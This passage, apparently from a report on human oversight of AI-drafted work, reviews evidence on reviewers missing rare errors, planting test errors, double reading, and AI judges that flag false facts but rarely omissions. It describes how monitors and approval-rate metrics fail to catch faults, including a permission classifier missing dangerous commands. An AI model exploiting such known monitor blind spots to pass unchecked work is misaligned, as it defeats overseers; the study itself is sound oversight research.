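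The same paper reports four attempts to show people where they had not yet looked. In the first, students searched crowded "Where's Waldo?" pictures for a character who appeared in only 10% of them. Each part of the picture stayed dim until an eye tracker registered that the student had looked at it. Students with this aid found 76% of the targets, and those without it found 65%. In the second, each part went dim after the student had looked at it. These students found only 53% of the targets, compared with 66% for students without the dimming. They also gave up about ten seconds sooner and seldom returned to a part they had already seen. Lighting up the parts in reading order, without eye tracking, also made people miss more targets. Neither eye-tracking version helped in a search for a letter T. Greying out the paragraphs that a reviewer has read could be similarly risky, because people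 can look at a paragraph without checking it.

Summarizing earlier work, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that video recording made people find more targets in general, but they still missed a larger share of rare targets than of common ones. In *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010) split the display by showing people half of the items first and adding the rest a second later, but this did not help either.

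Changing the instructions did remove the effect. Taylor and colleagues asked people to choose the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was there. But people then had to choose an item from every display, even when it contained no target. When Gillies and Kosovicheva also asked whether the chosen item was a target, people went back to missing the rare ones. Asking a reviewer to name the most doubtful sentence in every draft might fail in the same way.

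Wolfe and colleagues had more success when they made targets more common for short periods. In their experiment, described by Chen and Howe (2016) in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, participants judged 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a target, with no feedback. Interspersed among these images were ten bursts of 40 in which half contained a target and every answer got feedback. Participants missed rare targets at no higher a rate than common ones, but they also raised more false alarms. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, count this as the only one of seven manipulations by Wolfe and colleagues that increased detection. The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images. A planted error works on the same principle but can appear at any point in the day's work.

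### How planting works

For letters to patients, a clinic could plant errors like this:

1. A member of staff takes an AI-drafted letter that is known to be correct and makes a copy with one error, such as "50 mg" in place of "5 mg". They record what the error is and where.
2. Software puts the copy in the review queue, where it looks like any other draft.
3. The physician approves, corrects or rejects it. The software records whether they dealt with the planted error, because a physician who only changed the greeting has missed it.
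4. The software tells the physician that the letter was a test and shows them the error.
5. The software withdraws the copy, whatever the physician decided, so that it cannot be sent.

The clinic learns how many of the planted errors its physicians catch. They may also catch more of the real errors, but the clinic would need separate evidence to show that.

### Planted weapons at airports

Airports have the best-established system of this kind, threat image projection. It inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of passengers' bags, and screeners learn at once when they have found a fictional threat. Many countries require it. According to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger's *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), it is meant to make threats more common and to give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get.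 The system also scores screeners, and under an EU regulation, those at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners found 88% of the projected threats. They would not necessarily find 88% of real threats, which are much rarer and which smugglers have tried to hide.

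Some evidence suggests that the system improves detection as well as measuring it. Becker and colleagues cite work by Catchpole and colleagues in which detection rose at airports that had adopted the system, compared with those that had not. Screeners also said it made the job more engaging. But airports that introduce the system may improve training or supervision at the same time, so a comparison between airports is weaker evidence than an experiment. The system's performance data are also classified, so outside researchers can't easily check the benefit.

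### Four experiments with planted targets

Becker and colleagues tested the idea in the laboratory. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among similar-looking Ls. In one block, they judged 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T, and got no feedback. In the other, they judged 250 such displays plus 50 extra ones. For about half of the students, all 50 extra displays contained a T and were scattered through the block. The rest saw the extra displays in a single burst, half of which contained a T. After each extra display, the students learned whether it had contained a T, and a red circle marked the location of any T.

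Both methods helped students find more of the real targets, by about the same amount. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. The scattered displays raised the share of all displays containing a T from 10% to 25%, and the burst raised it to about 17%.

In the second experiment, 160 students looked for two targets, a T and an O, each of which appeared in 10% of the 150 ordinary displays. The researchers varied how many of the 50 planted targets were Ts and how many were Os. The middle column of the table is calculated from the numbers of displays.

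| Share of planted targets that were of this kind | How common this target was, planted ones included | Detection of real targets of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | No significant change |
| 20% | 12.5% | Borderline rise (p = 0.05) |
| 50% | 20% | Rise |
| 80% | 27.5% | Rise |
| 100% | 32.5% | Largest rise |

When every planted target was a T, students found no more of the real Os, although they took slightly longer before answering that no target was there. Planting only Ts also made Os a smaller share of what the students saw, 7.5% instead of 10%.

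The third experiment used eye tracking to find out why. When 80% of the planted targets were of one kind and 20% of the other, 32 students found 75.6% of the real targets, up from 68.0% without planted ones. They looked first at items that resembled the common planted target, but did not look at significantly more items overall. As a result, they failed to look at the real target in 12.5% of cases, down from 17.8%. Once they had looked at a target, they were no better at recognising it.

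In the fourth experiment, some of the 81 students got feedback on the planted targets and others could not tell them from ordinary ones. Overall detection rose from 68.7% to 74.4%, and the rise did not differ significantly between the two groups. Becker and colleagues conclude that feedback is not essential and that planted targets work mainly because people come to expect targets of that kind. They inferred this change in expectation from the students' performance.

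The paper still recommends feedback. Students who got it were more accurate overall (75.1% versus 68.0%), but this comparison includes the block without planted targets, where nobody got feedback, so the groups may have differed for other reasons. Only students with feedback improved on the less common planted target, and that result would not be significant on a two-sided test. The practical argument for feedback is better, because without feedback people never learn about the planted targets they miss, so those targets cannot change what they expect.

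Planted targets reduced misses by about a quarter in the third experiment and just under a fifth in the fourth. This is a useful gain, but the students still missed about one real target in four. The near absence of false alarms may also be due to the task, since a T is easy to recognise once seen. When Chen and Howe compared planted targets with double screening on tumour-like images, planted targets came with more false alarms.

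### Feedback that makes errors seem common

Becker and colleagues' advice to give feedback appears to conflict with the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, in which the low-prevalence effect was stronger in experiments that gave feedback after every trial. The shift towards answering "nothing there" was 0.97 standard deviations larger in those experiments than in experiments without such feedback, but the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86) and the experiments may have differed in other ways.

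The two results are compatible if feedback works by changing what people expect. Routine feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, whereas feedback given only on planted errors always reports an error. A clinic should therefore tell the physician about planted errors immediately, but not routinely confirm that correct letters were correct. A weekly summary may work differently. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of feedback at the end of a block, but all six estimates came from a single publication.

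Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, tried to change people's expectations by giving them false scores. Students without medical training judged 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer. After each block, some read that most people missed 20% of cancers but that they were missing about 40%. These students then missed fewer cancers than students who got no feedback, but they raised more false alarms. Their sensitivity (d′) was no better, so they had only become more willing to answer "present". Students who read that they were doing better than average performed no differently from those without feedback.

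In a second experiment, the researchers told students that they were missing too many cancers and raising too many false alarms. Misses did not fall significantly, and false alarms rose. This feedback apparently did not help students tell cancers from healthy tissue.

Kunar and colleagues got a better result by emphasising why the task mattered. Students who read that careful searching might help to save lives missed fewer cancers than students who read a neutral text, with no detectable rise in false alarms. Signing a pledge to do one's best reduced misses in a letter search but not with mammograms. Each group had only 20 people, so these results need to be replicated. Still, explaining the consequences of a missed error takes little effort and, unlike giving false scores, does not require an employer to lie.

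Telling reviewers that errors are common may not have the same effect as letting them find some. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* cites evidence that expectations from experience affect a search differently than expectations from instructions.

### Choosing errors to plant in AI drafts

Planting errors to make people better at reviewing AI-written text or code is a reasonable idea borrowed from visual search, but none of the experiments described above tested it. The experiments with programmers, physicians and teachers used known errors only to measure performance. The programmers did improve after feedback on their first round, but practice may explain some of that gain. Consultants already recommend the method. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* quotes Leigh Coney of WorkWise Solutions, who advises inserting errors into AI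 outputs from time to time and sharing the results anonymously with the team.

If planting errors works for text, the choice of errors will probably matter a great deal. Wolfe and colleagues found that a frequent tool helped people find a rare tool, but a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help them find a rare gun. A clinic that planted only wrong doses might train its physicians to check numbers but leave them just as likely to miss a reply that fails to tell a parent to seek urgent care.

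Omissions are a difficult case because a missing warning has no shape, and the students in Becker and colleagues' study found more targets by looking first at items of the right shape. Planted omissions could help only if they led the reviewer to do something else, such as rereading the parent's message and asking what the reply should contain. They are easy to make, though, by deleting the warning from a correct reply and smoothing over the gap.

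The best planted errors are based on mistakes the AI system has already made. A software team could collect defects that its coding agent has produced, such as the timetable code that merged two adjoining classes, and put similar ones into other programs. The team should include harmful types of defect even if they have rarely occurred, because reviewers are least likely to expect those.

The collection also needs renewing. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, McCarley, Kramer and colleagues gave people five practice sessions in finding knives in X-ray images. People became better at recognising knives but no better at scanning the images, and they lost part of their recognition skill when the knives looked unfamiliar. A new AI model may stop misspelling drug names and start citing outdated guidance. Reviewers who practised on the old model's errors could then score well on planted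 errors while missing the new ones.

### How many to plant

Becker and colleagues planted one target for every five ordinary displays in their first experiment and one for every three in the others. In the example of 1,000 drafts, that would mean 200 to 333 extra a day. Planting fewer may save more time overall. The table combines that example with the miss rates from the first experiment on rare targets by Wolfe and colleagues (30% at 1% prevalence and 16% at 10%), with the miss rate at 2% estimated from those two. It assumes that reading a draft takes six minutes and, as in Lijo's example, that an escaped error wastes 600 minutes and repairing an error takes 10.

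| Planted drafts a day | Share of drafts with an error | Real errors caught, out of 10 | Extra reading | Time saved by catching more errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 7.0 | None | None |
| 10 | 2% | 7.4 | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| 100 | 10% | 8.4 | 10 hours | 14 hours |

If each planted error takes five minutes to prepare, 10 a day are still worthwhile, but 100 a day take more time than they save. The benefit could also disappear if reviewers slow down on every draft. In three of the four experiments by Becker and colleagues, students took 5% to 8% longer on displays without a target when other displays contained planted targets. A 5% slowdown would add five hours to 100 hours of daily reading. The calculation also leaves out false alarms and assumes that results for pictures hold for drafts.

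Planting only a few errors would probably have little effect on attention. In a simulation of camera surveillance described in FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon*, people missed about 45% of threats when two appeared in two hours, and 25% when 25 did. Programmers who took extra care after a visible failure also seemed to stop doing so after one correct program. A handful of planted errors a month might still be useful for checking the review process, although a score based on so few would have a very wide confidence interval.

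An organisation that cannot plant errors every day could give reviewers an occasional test with many errors. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students and found that accuracy when half of the displays contained a target correlated at 0.67 with accuracy when 10% did. Such a test could help the organisation choose reviewers, but they would catch a smaller share of the errors in ordinary work than in the test.

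### When reviewers recognise the test

Planted errors lose their value if reviewers can tell them from real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images with projected threats. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun that seemed to pass through another object or lay on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for threats inside a bag. The screeners had just completed an hour's training in spotting such flaws, so they would probably notice fewer at work. The researchers still warn that screeners could start looking for signs of a projected image instead of weapons.

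Reviewers of AI outputs might recognise a planted error when the draft concerns a patient the physician has never met, contains a sentence in a different style from the rest, or arrives without the usual attachments. An organisation can test for this by giving a few reviewers a mixture of planted and genuine errors and asking which are which. If they do much better than chance, their scores on planted errors are weak evidence of how they perform in their ordinary work.

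The organisation should tell reviewers that it plants errors, but not where. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted targets because a hospital could not deceive its radiologists. Secrecy would probably not last, since the first feedback message would reveal the practice. If managers penalise reviewers for missing planted errors but not for making needless corrections, reviewers have good reason to flag almost anything. The software should therefore record false alarms on genuine drafts as well as the planted errors that reviewers catch. Sharing results anonymously, as Coney suggests, would also make the programme feel less like a trap.

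### Keeping planted errors away from customers

A planted error that reaches a patient is worse than an ordinary mistake, because the clinic made it on purpose. If the clinic planted 100 errors a day and physicians caught 84% of them, they would approve the other 16, or 4,000 over 250 working days. If the software then failed to withdraw one in 1,000 of the approved errors, four patients a year would receive a letter the clinic had deliberately falsified.

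Removing a planted error should not depend on the reviewer or on a last-minute correction. The safest material is a copy of a letter the clinic has already sent, with no live address attached. Planting an error in a current letter is riskier and creates more work, because the physician who reviewed the altered version must still check the original, which could contain a real error. Code with planted errors should stay in a separate copy of the project that nobody can release. For an agent's commands, the software can ensure that a dangerous planted command never runs even if the reviewer approves it, as Anthropic did in its experiment with testers. The organisation must also keep planted drafts out of patient records and any data it later uses to train or test an AI system.

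## Adding a second reviewer, human or AI

Planted errors take up reviewing time. An organisation could instead use that time to have a second person or an AI system check the same drafts. A second reviewer adds more if they catch many errors and miss different ones from the first reviewer.

### How many errors two reviewers miss

In the example of 1,000 drafts, the reviewer misses 30% of the errors. Suppose a second reviewer also misses 30%, and every miss is random. The second reviewer misses 30% of the errors that got past the first, so the pair misses 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. On average, the pair misses 0.9 of the day's 10 errors, while one reviewer alone misses 3.

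But some errors may be invisible to both reviewers, such as outdated vaccination advice when neither physician knows that the guidance has changed. Let d be the share of errors that neither reviewer can see, and s the chance that a reviewer misses any other error. Each reviewer's miss rate is then

d + (1 − d)s = 0.30

If d is 15%, s is 0.15/0.85, or about 17.6%. Together, the reviewers miss all the invisible errors and a share s² of the rest:

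d + (1 − d)s² = 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.176² ≈ 0.18

The pair now misses about 18% of the errors, twice as many as before, although each reviewer alone still catches the same share. Adding more reviewers who miss the same errors would hardly help.

| Reviewers | Escaped errors a day if all misses are chance | Escaped errors a day if 15% of errors are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
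| 3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers find the same errors hard to spot, even if neither is certain to miss them. Suppose two reviewers work independently, and each misses 10% of one half of the errors and 50% of the other half. Each misses 30% overall, but the pair misses 13%, compared with 9% if all errors were equally hard to spot.

Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, use the same model to work backwards from results. They showed people every search display twice. If P₁ and P₂ are the miss rates on the two occasions and P₁₂ is the share of targets missed both times, then

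d = (P₁₂ − P₁P₂)/(1 − P₁ − P₂ + P₁₂)

An organisation could apply the formula to two reviewers who check outputs containing the same 100 planted errors. If each missed 30, including 18 that both missed, d would be about 16%.

When people searched for a T among Ls on a plain background, Li and colleagues found that nearly all misses were random. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* (Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe, 2026) reports that some other tasks also produce misses that tend to recur when people see the same display again. In both studies, the second look came from the same person. A different person might know something the first does not, so an error that one reviewer always misses could be obvious to another.

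Under the search formula, adding a second person has no advantage over giving the first more time. One reviewer who spends 12 minutes on each draft instead of six also catches 91% of the errors. A second person may still help because the first might not use the extra minutes, or might lack knowledge that the second has.

Reading 1,000 drafts again at six minutes each takes 100 hours and catches at most 2.1 more errors, so it is worthwhile only if preventing one error is worth more than about 48 hours of work. With the shared blind spot, the threshold rises to 81 hours. Rereading only the 200 drafts that the filter selected takes 20 hours and catches up to 1.9 more errors, which lowers the threshold to about 11 hours. The MASAI trial similarly reserved the second radiologist for the examinations with the highest risk scores.

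### Combining two verdicts

The 9% figure applies if the organisation acts whenever either reviewer flags a draft. Under this rule, it also acts on both reviewers' false alarms. The table shows three possible rules, assuming that each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of correct drafts and that the reviewers make mistakes independently.

| Rule | Errors caught, out of 10 | Correct drafts flagged, out of 990 |
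|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 7.0 | 50 |
| Two reviewers, either can flag | 9.1 | 97 |
| Two reviewers, both must flag | 4.9 | 2 |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 7.8 | 7 |

If both reviewers must flag a draft, the pair catches fewer errors than one would alone. That rule makes sense only when acting on a false alarm would do serious harm. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them.

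At the Australian screening service BreastScreen Victoria, as Chen and Howe describe, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third decides if they disagree. In the table, the third reviewer is no better than the other two and has to look at about 98 drafts a day. In practice, the third reviewer's task should be easier, because someone has already pointed to a suspected error. If the note reads "Letter: 50 mg. Medication list: 5 mg", the third reviewer does not have to search for the discrepancy. A third reviewer who settled every disagreement correctly would raise the result to 9.1 errors caught, with only two correct drafts flagged.

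Two reviewers can also flag the same letter for different reasons. In Chen and Howe's experiments, a third person stepped in when both searchers reported a target but marked different places. Software for reviewing drafts should likewise compare the suspected errors and not just the verdicts. Otherwise, two reviewers who each found a different mistake would appear to agree, and someone might correct only one of the mistakes.

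### Reading blind, in sequence or together

In a blind second reading, the second reviewer sees the draft but not the first reviewer's verdict. In a sequential reading, they see the first reviewer's corrections, comments or approval. Sequential reading is convenient, since a senior physician can look over a letter that a junior one has already corrected. But the first verdict may influence the second. When the Greek teachers believed a colleague had given a harsh grade, they did not, on average, fully correct it. Software could reduce this risk by hiding the first verdict until the second reviewer has recorded their own.

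Two people can also review a draft together. *Collaboration during visual search* (Malcolmson, Reynolds and Smilek, 2007) compared pairs who searched together with the pooled answers of people who searched alone. The pairs were less likely to detect a target, but they raised fewer false alarms and were better at telling displays with a target from those without one. They apparently wanted more evidence before reporting a target. These results favour separate readings when missed errors are the main concern, and joint readings when false alarms are a serious problem.

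In a thesis on searches of large houses for threatening items, Riggs suggests that the advice to work independently may hold for novices, but that the key to coordinating a pair is training them to double-check each other.

### Whether pairs find more rare targets

Psychologists disagree about whether a second searcher offsets the low-prevalence effect. In experiments that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007, two people searched the same simulated luggage X-rays for rare weapons. Chen and Howe take the results to mean that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too. Peltier and Becker also list pairing searchers among the remedies that did not raise detection.

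Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips, in *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*, describe the same results as a small reduction in misses and suspect that some misses came from pressing the "absent" key out of habit. They therefore let participants in their own experiments correct such slips. Students without medical training judged 1,000 mammograms, 2% of which contained a cancer. In the experiment shown in the last row of the table, they had to look for several kinds of mass, some benign.

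| Task | Cancers missed by one reader | Cancers missed by two readers |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of mass, pair in the same room | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| One kind of mass, pair in separate rooms | 6.5% | 0% |
| Several kinds of mass, pair in separate rooms | 17% | about 6% |

Pairing clearly helped. If the misses of readers in separate rooms had been independent, both readers would have missed about 0.4% of the cancers when there was one kind of mass, which is consistent with the 0% observed. With several kinds, both would have missed about 3%, half the actual figure, so some cancers may have been hard for everyone. This difference is only suggestive, because each experiment had just 12 pairs.

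When two readers worked in separate rooms, Kunar and colleagues counted a cancer as found if either reported it. This rule raised detection by making the pair more likely to report a cancer, but it did not make them measurably better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. In the harder task, when masses were rare, individuals raised false alarms on about 7% of healthy images. If two readers' false alarms fell on different images, the pair's rate would be about 13%. Pairs who worked in the same room and had to agree on an answer did become better at telling the images apart, much like the pairs who worked together in the 2007 experiment by Malcolmson and colleagues.

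In the harder task, half of the pairs read the images in opposite orders, so that each reader was fresh for the images the other saw when tired. This made no detectable difference to misses, and a large clinical trial by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no effect on the number of cancers detected. Organisations therefore have little reason to reverse the queue for the second reviewer.

Evidence from clinics is mixed. Kunar and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading detected more cancers and led to fewer recalls of healthy women, but they also cite later reviews of digital mammography that found no significant difference on either measure. Clinics cannot count missed cancers directly, because they learn of a miss only if the cancer turns up later.

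### Leaving the work to the other reviewer

A reviewer who knows that someone else will check the draft has less reason to be careful. In Lijo's example, an escaped error wastes 600 minutes and a repair takes 10. If a second reviewer catches 70% of the errors that the first misses, a miss by the first reviewer wastes an average of 187 minutes. The first reviewer's break-even error rate therefore rises from 0.85% to 2.8%.

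If 10% of drafts contain an error, adding a second reviewer cuts the first reviewer's best checking time from 12.3 minutes to 6.3. The pair still lets through an error in 0.85% of drafts, exactly the share one reviewer would let through alone. If fewer than 2.8% of drafts contain an error, the first reviewer has no reason to check at all.

This prediction assumes that people weigh their effort precisely, and the mammogram experiments give some reason to doubt it. Kunar and colleagues told students when a person in another room would read the same images, and that the researchers would combine the two readers' answers. The students did not answer significantly faster than when they worked alone, but they typically took only about a second per image either way, so they had little time to save. A physician with a full queue and a trusted colleague might behave differently.

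An organisation could reduce the temptation by recording each reviewer's catch rate separately. It could also avoid telling the first reviewer which drafts will get a second reading. The search formula suggests that the first reviewer would then check more than if they knew a second reading was coming, but less than if they knew there would be none.

### A second reader or planted targets

Chen and Howe compared double screening to planting extra targets, keeping the workload the same. In the double-screening condition, 4% of images contained a target. Two people searched each image, and a third settled disagreements. In the other condition, one person searched each image and spent the time saved on extra images, all of which contained a target. These raised the overall share of images with a target to 44%, and the searchers got feedback on them. Other participants then checked any ordinary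 image the searcher had flagged.

In the first experiment, people looked for a faint T on a noisy background. Planted targets probably led them to find more real targets, but also to raise more false alarms. The evidence that they became better at telling images with a T from images without one was weak, with odds of about three to one in favour. The second experiment used blurry discs that resembled tumours. Planted targets again seemed to raise detection, but the false alarm rate nearly tripled, to around 20%, and people showed no sign of becoming better at telling a tumour from a harmless disc.

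Chen and Howe therefore do not recommend a clinical trial of their method. Their experiments had only 14 searchers each, and the two conditions combined verdicts in different ways, so the result does not isolate the effect of the planted targets. It does suggest that planting is a poor substitute for a second reader when false alarms are harmful and targets are hard to recognise. A false alarm about a dose that someone can check in ten seconds matters much less than calling back a healthy woman for tests. Neither experiment combined planted targets with double screening, which an organisation could do if it had enough reviewing time.

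### AI systems that look for planted errors

An AI system can read every draft a second time for a fraction of the cost of a person. Litvak tested such systems by running ten psychology papers, each with ten planted errors, through leading language models and two commercial review tools.

The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors at about 30 cents per paper, while the worst caught 30. The general-purpose models together caught 91, and all the systems together caught 93. Asking the same model three times found no further errors, although Litvak did not try settings that would make its answers vary more. These results suggest that adding a different model would catch more errors than repeating the same one.

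The misses were still far from independent. If each of the eleven set-ups had missed errors at its actual rate but independently of the others, the chance that all eleven would miss a given error would be about 1 in 6,500. Instead, all eleven missed seven of the 100 errors. All seven were passages that Litvak had deleted. For example, one paper no longer contained the statement that it reported all its measures and exclusions, and none of the set-ups flagged its absence.

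Litvak did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and the eleven set-ups together made 3,641, an average of 364 per paper, although many must have been duplicates. A comment that did not match a planted error was not necessarily wrong, because the original papers also had faults. Still, someone would have to sort through the comments, and hundreds of them could easily cause alert fatigue.

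An AI model decided whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak only spot-checked its decisions. The individual scores are already out of date because stronger models have come out since the tests, which ran from March to June 2026, but the pattern may last longer. Litvak cites a similar benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues in eight other subject areas, where the best set-up found 71.6% of the errors.

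### Omissions in clinical notes

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* examines omissions by AI systems that listen to medical consultations and draft the clinical notes. In three published audits of such systems, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. Developers often use a second model, called a judge, to compare the note with the transcript and flag problems.

The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a complete note and a copy in which they had removed, added or altered one fact. They measured how often a judge gave the faulty copy a lower score than the complete note, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. Eight versions of the judge scored 79% to 94% when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% when one had been removed.

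In practice, a judge sees only one version of a note and has to decide whether to flag it. The researchers tried five kinds of remedy, and none produced a usable detector. They told the judge to look for missing facts as well as false ones, asked for a score instead of a yes or no, asked eight times and combined the answers, reworded the instructions, and let a program rewrite the instructions automatically. Telling the judge to look for missing facts, for instance, made it flag far more notes with omissions, but also far more notes that were complete.

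| Judge | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for false statements only (yes or no) | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Also looks for missing facts (yes or no) | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Also looks for missing facts (eight scores combined) | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Lists the facts, then checks each one (several steps) | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Lists the facts, then checks each one (single prompt) | 36.9% | 6.2% |

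One rewording doubled the share of omissions that a judge flagged, from 13% to 26%, without causing more false alarms. But that judge also flagged 12% of complete notes, which is too many for routine use.

The methods in the last two rows, which first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, worked better. The paper's explanation is that an omission leaves no text for a judge to examine, but a list replaces "is anything missing?" with specific questions such as "does the note mention the penicillin allergy?" The better of the two methods still missed nearly two-thirds of the omissions. Both failed when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note, for example when a finding was missing from the examination section but still appeared in the conclusions.

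The researchers had the judges in the first three rows answer without extended reasoning to keep costs down. Those judges did poorly, but ones that reason at length might do better, since the single prompt in the last row worked only when the researchers gave the model room to reason. In a smaller test, a judge from another model family flagged about 20% of omissions with few false alarms.

### Why another AI system may add less than a person

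The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, so people may not share this weakness. Suppose 4 of the day's 10 errors are omissions, and an AI reader catches 80% of the other errors but only 10% of the omissions, or 52% of all errors. Two such systems, if their misses were otherwise random, would together miss 3.5 errors. Replacing one of them with a person who also catches 52% of errors, but is equally good at both kinds, would reduce that to 2.3.

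Peer review provides similar evidence. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI systems. When the researchers paired criticisms of the same paper from two different AI systems, 21% of the pairs made essentially the same point, compared with 3% of pairs from two human reviewers.

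One AI system raised about 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, nearly the same share as another human did (26%). Three AI systems together raised 46%. No human reviewer had raised about a quarter of the AI systems' criticisms, and the scientists judged 82% of those to be correct. An AI reviewer can therefore add new criticisms to those of a human panel, but a panel made up only of AI reviewers would miss much of what people notice.

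This is indirect evidence about whether reviewers miss the same errors, because nobody knew every fault in the papers. Each AI system could also make at most five criticisms, while human reviews had no limit, so the AI systems may have concentrated on the same obvious problems. Kim and colleagues used another AI model to decide which criticisms matched, and corrected the percentages for that model's measured error rate. Two systems can raise many of the same points and still each catch some errors that the other misses, so the overlap is consistent with Litvak's finding that pooling models helps.

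People and AI systems can have blind spots in common, too, as Anthropic's testers and its permission classifier apparently did with some dangerous commands.

### Different blind spots and an outside reference

Zietsman (2026) argues that using AI to review AI-written code is circular unless the reviewer has something to compare the code with. Given only the code, a reviewer can tell whether it is consistent and conventional, but not whether it does what the customer wanted. A model from another company may have different blind spots, but it still has to infer what the customer wanted. Zietsman concludes that a second AI needs both blind spots that differ from the first's and an external reference to check against. For code, the reference is ideally an executable specification, a statement of required behaviour that software can run as a test.

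Three small experiments with planted bugs illustrate the argument. In the first, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reviewed five functions with textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years, and caught them all every time. In the second, the bugs broke rules from particular professions. Claude caught most of them, but in five attempts it never noticed that a function used the wrong method to estimate interest rates. In an initial run, comments in the code had accidentally stated the correct rules, giving Claude the reference it was supposed to lack. Zietsman removed the comments and repeated the test.

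In the third experiment, four AI reviewers from three model families checked five more functions. One function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Google's Gemini caught this error in all five attempts, and the other three reviewers never did. Claude's output described the swapped values as the official ones. Another function broke a medical coding rule about which codes can serve as a patient's main diagnosis, and all four reviewers missed the error every time. Tests written from the correct rules caught every bug in all three experiments.

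A different model was enough to catch the fuel error, but catching the coding error required the rule itself. However, Zietsman planted the bugs and knew what they were when the tests were written, so the tests' perfect score means little. A real specification might not mention the rule that the code breaks. Each experiment used only five functions, so the results illustrate the argument but do not show how often it applies.

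The same applies to letters. Like a physician, an AI reviewer needs the medication list to catch a wrong dose. To notice that a reply fails to send a sick child to urgent care, it needs the parent's message and preferably the clinical guidance. A clinic that wants to add a second AI system should probably give its existing system these documents first.

### When the AI reader finds nothing

When an AI reader finds no omissions, that is weak evidence that nothing is missing. If 20% of clinical notes omit an important fact, a note that is not flagged by the judge that combines eight scores still has a 19.7% chance of an omission. With the best method, the single prompt that lists the facts, the chance falls to 14.4%.

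The reviewer may still treat the note as checked. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error and an AI reader supposedly catches 70% of those errors with almost no false alarms. About 3.2% of the drafts it passes should then contain an error, and under Lijo's formula the best checking time for those drafts falls from 12.3 minutes to 6.7. But if all the errors are omissions that the AI reader cannot detect, 10% of the drafts it passes still contain an error. A reviewer who spends 6.7 minutes on each draft then misses an error in 2.6% of them, three times as many as without the AI reader.

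None of the experiments with AI readers measured how a clean report affects the person who reads the draft next. The closest evidence comes from mammograms, where Patterson and Kunar found that students missed more cancers when software displayed an all-clear beside unmarked images. The participants were not specialists and were checking images rather than drafts, but the finding is consistent with the calculation.

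As with alerts, the person should probably read the draft before seeing the AI reader's findings. The findings should include what the system compared, such as "all four doses match the medication list", and what it did not check, such as whether the advice is complete. A physician who sees only "No problems found" might skip the search for a missing warning without realizing that nobody has done it yet.

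## Measuring whether a review catches errors

An organisation that adds a second reader, plants errors or redesigns the review screen needs to know whether its reviewers now catch more errors. Its software probably records how many drafts they approve, how long they take and what they change, but none of this measures the share of errors they catch.

### What routine records show

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. Officers accepted what it recommended 95% of the time, according to an external audit. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, cites this figure as a reason to ask whether the officers were using their own judgement. The figure alone cannot show whether they were, and the 97% approval rate for permission prompts has the same limitation.

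If p is the prevalence of errors, H the catch rate and F the share of correct drafts that reviewers flag, then

approval rate = 1 − pH − (1 − p)F

When errors are rare, the approval rate mostly reflects false alarms. If 1% of outputs contain errors, catching all of them instead of none lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point, while a rise in false alarms from 2% to 5% of correct outputs lowers it by about three. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly warns that a high correction rate does not always mean good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside such figures.

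Time records can show that a review did not happen, since nobody can check a two-page letter in two seconds. But a physician who spends ten minutes on the letter may still not have opened the medication list.

Counting edits can overstate or understate how many errors reviewers catch. Some physicians edited AI-drafted messages but left the planted error in. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) had 12 experts score teaching videos and then showed them an AI system's scores, some of them deliberately wrong. The experts rated how far they agreed with each AI score and could also revise their own. An expert whose first score was right could reject the AI's score and change nothing, which an edit count would record as a miss. The agreement ratings were more informative. When one deliberately wrong score and one correct score were chosen at random, the wrong one could be identified from the ratings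 about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

Self-reported confidence is no better, since the programmers were confident in 79% of the tasks where they left a silent defect.

### Two standards for success

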